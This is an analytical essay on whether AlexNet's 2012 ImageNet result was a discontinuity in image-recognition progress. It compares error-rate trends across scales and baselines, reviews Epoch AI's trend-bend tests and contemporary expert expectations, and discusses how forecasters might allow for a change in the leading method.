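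The fourth row changes the answer most. If NEC had not entered in 2010, XRCE would have won with an error rate of 33.6%, and the winning error rate would have fallen by 7.8 points over the next year instead of 2.4. AlexNet would then have been two to 18 months ahead of schedule.

NEC entered, so its score belongs in a record of the best available results, but that record may understate how fast pipelines were improving. XRCE's own gain may overstate the pace of improvement, because a team that starts behind has more room to improve. If the normal pace lay between the two, with error rates falling 9% to 23% a year, AlexNet was 0.7 to 4.1 years ahead on the logarithmic scale.

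The last row instead shows how long pipelines would have needed to reach AlexNet's 16.4% error without neural networks. It starts from the 2012 runner-up rather than the 2011 winner, so there is no elapsed year to subtract. Pipeline error had fallen by two points in two years, and AlexNet's was another 9.8 points lower. At the old pace, pipelines would have reached 16.4% in about 2022 on the raw scale, 2025 on the logarithmic scale and 2029 on the reciprocal scale.

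Those dates are probably too late, because the new dog breeds seem to have made the 2012 test harder. Two other teams' results suggest that the runner-up would have had an error rate of 23% to 25% on the 2011 test. If so, pipelines were improving faster than the contest scores show, and they would have needed about 5 to 8 years to match AlexNet on the logarithmic scale instead of 13. This assumes that the 2010 and 2011 tests were equally hard and that AlexNet's proportional lead would have been the same on the 2011 test as on the 2012 test.

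### Could another scale reverse the verdict?

The baseline matters more than the scale. In most rows the reciprocal scale gives about twice as many years as the raw scale, while the figures in the logarithmic column range from 0.7 to 12.7.

Many statistical models of test scores use the log-odds, which here is the logarithm of the ratio of error rate to accuracy. On that scale, AlexNet would be 3.7 years ahead of the contest winners' trend. Changing the scale alone would give a lead of ten years only with a scale as extreme as one divided by the cube of the error rate, which gives 11.4 years. There is no obvious reason to expect steady progress on that scale.

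A forum post, *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good y-axis, since a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse. Top-5 error at least has a plain meaning, but that meaning doesn't determine the scale on which the error should change at a steady rate.

### What a ten-year jump would have required

The error rate that AlexNet needed for a ten-year lead depends on the baseline as well as the scale.

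| Baseline | Raw scale | Logarithmic scale | Reciprocal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners | −0.6% | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| Best methods on the 2010 test photographs | −1.8% | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Contest winners if NEC had not entered in 2010 | −60.0% | 1.4% | 7.3% |

No program could have passed the raw test, so we can learn nothing about AlexNet from the negative result. Passing would have been possible if the 2011 winner's error rate had been just 0.1 points higher, at 25.9% instead of 25.8%. The earlier gain would then have been 2.3 points, and a program with an error rate of 0.6% or less would have passed.

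The tests on the other two scales could have come out positive, but only with an extraordinary result. Without NEC's entry, a positive test on the logarithmic scale would have required an error of 1.4%, lower than any winner's in the contest's history.

### Precise scores, uncertain trend

The scores themselves are precise. The logarithmic figure varies only from 3.8 to 4.3 years across the confidence interval that Russakovsky and colleagues give for AlexNet's error.

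Chance affects the result somewhat more through the earlier scores, because the calculation divides by the difference between them. By the standard formula for a proportion, that difference, a gain of 2.4 points, has a 99.9% interval of about 1.8 to 3.0 points. Across that interval, AlexNet is roughly 2 to 4.5 years ahead on the raw scale, 3 to 6 on the logarithmic scale and 4 to 8 on the reciprocal scale. All three ranges are below ten years, so the random choice of test photographs is very unlikely to have hidden a ten-year jump.

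Uncertainty about the trend is much larger, and more test photographs would not reduce it. Statisticians usually estimate how far results scatter around a line from

$$s^2=\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is a result, ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the line's value for that year and n is the number of results. With two results, both the sum and n − 2 are zero, so the formula gives no answer.

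The verdict would change if the normal pace of improvement were somewhat slower. On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet would count as a ten-year discontinuity if pipelines normally cut their error by 4% a year or less. The only yearly cut on record was 8.5%.

### Could older benchmarks lengthen the baseline?

PASCAL VOC began in 2005 and Caltech-101 dates from 2004, so they might be able to supply the missing years. AI Impacts has sometimes used one trend to fill a gap in another. One example in its methodology is the *Great Eastern*, a very large ship of the 1850s. The group had no long record of the world's largest ships to compare it with.

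The group did have size data for the Royal Navy, and it knew that a recent navy ship had been the largest in the world. The world's largest ship can never be smaller than the navy's largest, so the world record started at or above the navy's and ended level with it. It therefore could not have grown faster than the navy's. Even at the navy's rate of growth, the *Great Eastern* was far ahead of trend.

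Older image benchmarks set no such limit, because a program's error on Caltech-101 does not put a floor or a ceiling under the best possible error on ILSVRC. The simplest alternative is to assume that error falls at the same proportional rate on different benchmarks. The results show how unsafe that is:

| Source of the earlier pace | Yearly cut in error | AlexNet's lead on the logarithmic scale |
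|---|---|---|
| Better encodings on Caltech-101, 2006–2010 | 3.5% | 12 years |
| Contest winners on ILSVRC, 2010–2011 | 8.5% | 4 years |
| Best methods on CIFAR-10, 2010–2011 | 27% | 5 months |

(The record on MNIST hardly moved from 2003 to 2009, and at that pace AlexNet would have been more than a century ahead.)

None of these rates is a good substitute for an ILSVRC trend. The Caltech-101 figure covers improvements to one part of the pipeline, and the CIFAR-10 figure covers a single year on tiny photographs. The benchmarks also posed different problems, so a technique could help a lot on one and very little on another. Krizhevsky and colleagues observe that the main concern on Caltech-101 is overfitting, because the dataset is so small, whereas on ILSVRC the speed at which a large network could learn mattered greatly.

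PASCAL VOC results can't give a rate of improvement without a further assumption, because there is no agreed way to convert a gain in mAP into a fall in top-5 error. They can still provide indirect evidence on whether improvement in recognition pipelines was speeding up or slowing down.

Researchers have a more careful way to join benchmarks, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the systems together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses it to compare language models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model gets a higher rating for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and that a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. A common version of this idea, which the group has used for mathematics questions, gives the probability that system i answers question j correctly as

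$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the system's ability, b<sub>j</sub> is the question's difficulty and a<sub>j</sub> describes how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If a<sub>j</sub> is 1, a system with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 1 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 3.

This method can compare two systems that share no benchmark, but only if results from other systems link their benchmarks. Those links were weak in image recognition before 2012 because researchers mostly tested full-sized pipelines on Caltech-101, VOC and ILSVRC, and deep networks on digits, traffic signs and small photographs.

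The method also assumes that each system has a single ability across all tests. This is a reasonable simplification for a finished language model, which answers all the questions without retraining. But image researchers trained their programs anew for each benchmark, and the amount of training data could decide the result. On Caltech-101, the same kind of network did far better if it had first been trained on ImageNet, so it had no single ability to estimate.

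Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the group's work "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together". For images, it would be safer to run programs built with the methods of 2006 and 2008 on the ILSVRC 2010 test photographs, whose labels are public. This would extend the baseline by several years without joining any benchmarks, but someone would have to rebuild the programs without using later improvements.

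### A trend long enough to test for a bend

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows what analysts can do with a longer record. The group rated 149 language models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept each one that beat all earlier models. This left 17 record-setting results. It then compared a straight line through them with a line that bends once:

$$y=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

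Here y is the capability rating, t is the date and τ is the date of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards.

A bent line will nearly always fit better than a straight one because it has more adjustable numbers, so the group used two measures that penalise the extra ones. The first is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

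$$\text{AIC}=n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}+2k$$

where n is the number of results, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of adjustable numbers, two for the straight line and four for the bent one. Lower values are better. The second, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces the 2 with ln n, which is a heavier penalty here.

| | Straight line | Bent line |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
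| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The bent line scores better on both measures. To check how much this depended on particular models, Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from its data. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. The date of the bend is less certain than its existence, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The later slope could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

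The evidence for the bend is good but not overwhelming. Epoch AI calculated that the AIC values favour it by a ratio of 13.5 to 1. Seventeen results are few for a model with four adjustable numbers, and the usual small-sample correction to AIC would reduce the ratio to about 4 to 1. Only six of the 17 results came before the bend. Epoch AI also did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would mean progress had been speeding up all along.

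The same test would have been meaningless for ImageNet in 2012. There had been only three contests, and a bent line can pass exactly through any three points, wherever the bend falls between the first and last year. The squared errors would be zero and the AIC infinitely low, so the test would have favored a bend unless the three results lay on a straight line. It needs several results on each side of a possible bend to tell whether the change is larger than the ordinary scatter around each part of the line.

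The leading ILSVRC scores are precise, but that does not make up for how few there are. Epoch AI's data gives GPT-4, a language model from March 2023, a rating of 125.8 with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7, which is proportionally far wider than the interval for any leading ILSVRC entry. Epoch AI could still test for a bend in the trend because it had many more results.

A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), added smooth curves to the comparison. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, used them to predict later results, and repeated this with more data. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines usually described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several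 smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

On the fourth measure, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which left little chance of detecting a break. ImageNet's record before AlexNet was similarly short.

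The follow-up also required at least four or five results before fitting any curve. With one contest a year, ImageNet would not have had enough until 2013 or 2014, and by then the trend would have included AlexNet's score.

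## Could the drop have been forecast in 2011?

At the end of 2011, anyone predicting the next ILSVRC winner's error rate had two earlier scores, 28.2% from 2010 and 25.8% from 2011. A straight line through them gives nearly the same forecast for 2012 on every scale.

| | Raw scale | Logarithmic scale | Reciprocal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2012 (actual winner 16.4%) | 23.4% | 23.6% | 23.8% |
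| Forecast for 2014 (actual winner 6.7%) | 18.6% | 19.8% | 20.6% |
| When the line reaches 16.4% | Autumn 2015 | Autumn 2016 | Summer 2018 |

The forecasts for 2012 differ by only 0.4 points, and all are at least 7 points too high. The forecasts for 2014 are 12 to 14 points too high.

A more optimistic forecaster could have used the faster pace at which XRCE, the 2011 winner, had improved its own pipeline. At that pace, the 2012 winner would have had an error rate of 18.0% to 20.9%, depending on the scale, which is much closer to the actual result. But XRCE had mostly been catching up with NEC, so in 2011 there was little reason to expect it to improve as much again.

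The straight-line extrapolation was a reasonable forecast for feature pipelines. The best pipeline of 2012 would probably have had an error of 23% to 25% on the easier 2011 test. The extrapolation failed because a different kind of program won.

### What specialists wrote before the result

Statements made before October 2012 are the best evidence of what people expected, because people looking back on a famous result may exaggerate how surprised they were or how much they foresaw.

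Yann LeCun had been developing convolutional networks since the late 1980s, and he was open about their weaknesses in his lecture slides. LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, lists wins over support vector machines on digits and toys, including an error of 7.8% compared with 43.3% on one version of NORB. But he reports that a convolutional network trained only on labelled images got just 20% right on Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category. LeCun (2009) gave the figure as 29.0%, compared with 64.6% for a SIFT pipeline from 2006.

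LeCun's explanation was that such a network had too many parameters to learn from so few labels, although he added "or so we thought". ILSVRC soon offered about 1,200 labelled photographs per category, 40 times as many. However, in his slides LeCun proposed solving the problem by learning from unlabelled images, which AlexNet did not do.

In 2012 LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, to withdraw a paper. Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled in 2017 that the conference had rejected it because a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. The episode suggests that reviewers were hostile to neural networks, but it is not evidence of what anyone expected from ILSVRC. The 2017 account also describes a withdrawn paper as rejected, so recollections like this need to be treated with care.

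Other researchers expected slow progress in AI generally. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in May 2012 that, with important exceptions, the best software for most vision and language tasks tends to plateau well below human ability, after which improvement is "extremely difficult and extremely slow". *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) quotes this passage and a later email in which Davis acknowledges Hinton's "startling" success, though he places it in PASCAL VOC instead of ILSVRC. A year after AlexNet, Davis's *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) still described automated vision as far below human abilities.

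In the summer of 2012, the economist Robin Hanson guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Several long-standing researchers at a conference on probability in AI roughly agreed. Hanson kept adding answers from other fields, and nobody reported any acceleration until 2014. The answers were informal and few concerned vision, but they suggest that people noticed faster progress only after it had been going on for some time.

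### What people remembered afterwards

Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that he had been one of the sceptics. By his account, the field dismissed MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets" and did not expect neural networks to compete with hand-designed features. He recalled telling Hinton that the networks would have to succeed on the real-world datasets vision researchers used. Malik likes to think that this conversation helped inspire AlexNet.

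Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, did not expect a breakthrough either. In a memoir quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she recalls that after two contests with only incremental gains, "it was time to start wondering if we'd lost" the bet on a large dataset. She at first disbelieved the 2012 result, because she and most of her colleagues considered neural networks outdated.

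The Toronto team was more optimistic, but not unanimously. Ilya Sutskever learned about the ImageNet dataset in 2011 and, by his own account, realised that Krizhevsky's code could handle it. He told Quartz that this was "highly non-obvious" at the time (*The inside story of how AI got good enough to dominate*). Hinton resisted at first because the network would depend on human labels, and he wanted networks that learned without them. He later summed up the project by saying "Ilya thought we should do it", according to the University of Toronto's *The neural network that led to a Nobel Prize is preserved*.

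Quartz also reports that the team needed six months to match the existing ImageNet results and another six to reach the score it submitted. If so, the network did not match those results until about the spring of 2012. At the end of 2011, even AlexNet's developers probably had no result to justify forecasting a 16.4% error rate.

LeCun gave a slightly different account in a 2013 email that Grace reproduces. He said the team had spent eight months trying tricks, and that the whole computer vision community was "stunned" by the result. He wrote this within about a year of the contest, so it is better evidence of the reaction than the later recollections.

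### A survey of progress in 2013

Katja Grace studied how fast algorithms improve and whether they improve smoothly or in jumps. She wrote the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and covered six areas: logic puzzles, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning.

Her image data came from a series of face recognition tests, the latest held in 2006, and from PASCAL VOC, which had results up to 2012 for classification, detection, segmentation and recognising actions. She reprinted the organisers' charts and did not calculate a yearly rate of improvement for any of these tasks. ImageNet has no chart and appears only under "anecdotal evidence", in LeCun's email and in the Google and Stanford team's claim of a 70% relative improvement.

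Grace did find rates of improvement in other areas. For example, chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one rank a year for three. She concluded that algorithms tend to improve in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve over years. In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking steeply, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. She also warned that progress that slows when measured on one scale always accelerates on some other scale.

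Someone who had reached the same general conclusion in 2011 would have trusted the straight line more, and so been more surprised by AlexNet. However, the survey is a weak test of that conclusion for image recognition because its charts left out the clearest candidate for a jump. AI Impacts later noted that nobody had updated the findings since 2013 and that machine learning had sped up.

### Would the inputs have given a better forecast?

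A forecaster in 2011 could have asked whether neural networks were about to overtake hand-designed pipelines, rather than projecting the past trend in error rates forward. Graphics processors had made large networks practical, ImageNet had supplied the labeled images, and networks were already winning contests on small images.

Dotan and Milli (2020) explain in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that one method may be better when training data is scarce and another when it is plentiful, so their error curves cross as datasets grow. By 2011, convolutional networks were far behind on Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category, and ahead on MNIST, with about 6,000. ILSVRC was in between, with about 1,200. It was therefore plausible that convolutional networks would win on ILSVRC, but these results did not show whether they would.

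The networks' results on other benchmarks allow a more specific forecast. It assumes that a pipeline would have had an error of 23.6% in 2012, as the logarithmic line implies, and that the ratio of network error to pipeline error would have been the same on ILSVRC as on an earlier test.

| Comparison available by the end of 2011 | Network's error divided by rival's | Implied error in ILSVRC 2012 |
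|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, final | 0.14 | 3.3% |
| Traffic signs, online stage | 0.49 | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-10, compared with a coding method from 2010 | 0.77 | 18.1% |
| ImageNet, about 22,000 categories | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| ImageNet, about 10,000 categories | 0.97 | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10, compared with the best rival | 1.05 | 24.9% |
| Caltech-101 | 2.01 | 47.3% |

These new calculations cover a very wide range of outcomes, and choosing the row closest to 16.4% requires hindsight. A forecaster in 2011 would have had good reason to trust the two ImageNet rows most, because they used the same kind of photographs. Those rows imply an error rate of about 22% or 23%, which is hardly better than the straight-line forecast.

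Computing power was no easier to judge. By a rough estimate, IDSIA's network of January 2011 would have needed nearly six days for each pass through the ILSVRC photographs, or almost a year and a half for ninety passes. AlexNet made about ninety passes in less than a week, partly because its first layer skipped most positions in the image and the team had written very fast code. A forecaster could not have inferred those design choices from the price or speed of graphics processors.

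Interest in graphics processors was not obviously growing either. Downloads of Nvidia's CUDA software peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted by Understanding AI.

### Was it foreseeable?

Sutskever apparently foresaw AlexNet's success, which is the strongest evidence that it could have been forecast. The main ingredients, including the data, were public. LeCun had identified the shortage of labelled data, and ImageNet had ended it. Hinton recalls telling a thousand machine-learning researchers in 2009 to buy Nvidia cards, after his group had used them to train a network to recognise speech.

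Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team at IDSIA won four computer vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber rejects the claim by LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. He may have wanted credit for his team's work, but anyone following those contests had a reason to take neural networks seriously.

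However, earlier confidence in neural networks had often been misplaced. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the networks of the 1980s fell short of their advocates' very high expectations. Someone who had predicted a breakthrough on ordinary photographs every year from 1990 would have been wrong more than twenty times before 2012. Sutskever's conviction is famous because he turned out to be right, and researchers who were equally sure of ideas that failed had less reason to tell journalists about them.

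Experts who believed in neural networks also disagreed about what was missing. LeCun, in his slides, and Hinton, in his first reaction, both favoured learning without labels. The Google and Stanford network of December 2011 used that approach, which must have looked more promising at the time.

The 2012 score also depended on two graduate students in Toronto persuading their supervisor to enter, which no one could have predicted from trends in chips and datasets. Without their entry, a pipeline built on hand-designed features would have won with a slightly higher error than in 2011, and a straight-line projection of earlier error rates would have looked too optimistic.

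A well-informed observer in 2011 could therefore have thought that a neural network had a real chance of overtaking the pipelines within a few years. Predicting that it would happen in 2012, or that the error rate would be near 16%, would have taken luck or inside knowledge, and even the Toronto team may not have had that knowledge yet.

### Forecasting when the leading method may change

A line through past scores forecasts the performance of methods like those that produced them. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, makes a similar point about language, where a new network design called the transformer brought a sudden improvement. It warns that past trend lines may miss such changes.

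A forecaster could allow for this by keeping the line and adding a separate chance that a new method takes over. Suppose a forecaster in 2011 expected an error of 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a bell curve, the chance of 16.4% or lower would have been about 1 in 6,000. Suppose the forecaster had also allowed a 10% chance that a new method would cut the error by a third, to 15.7%, with the same spread. The average forecast would have fallen by less than a point, to 22.8%, but the chance of 16.4% or lower would have risen to about 1 in 16.

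The 10% is hard to choose. It can't be based on AlexNet, which people study because the new method won. A proper estimate would need a list of rival methods that looked promising at some date, including the forgotten ones, and a count of how many took the lead within a few years. A forecast that neural networks would win every contest in classifying ordinary photographs in 2012 would have been right about ILSVRC but wrong about PASCAL VOC, where a feature pipeline won.
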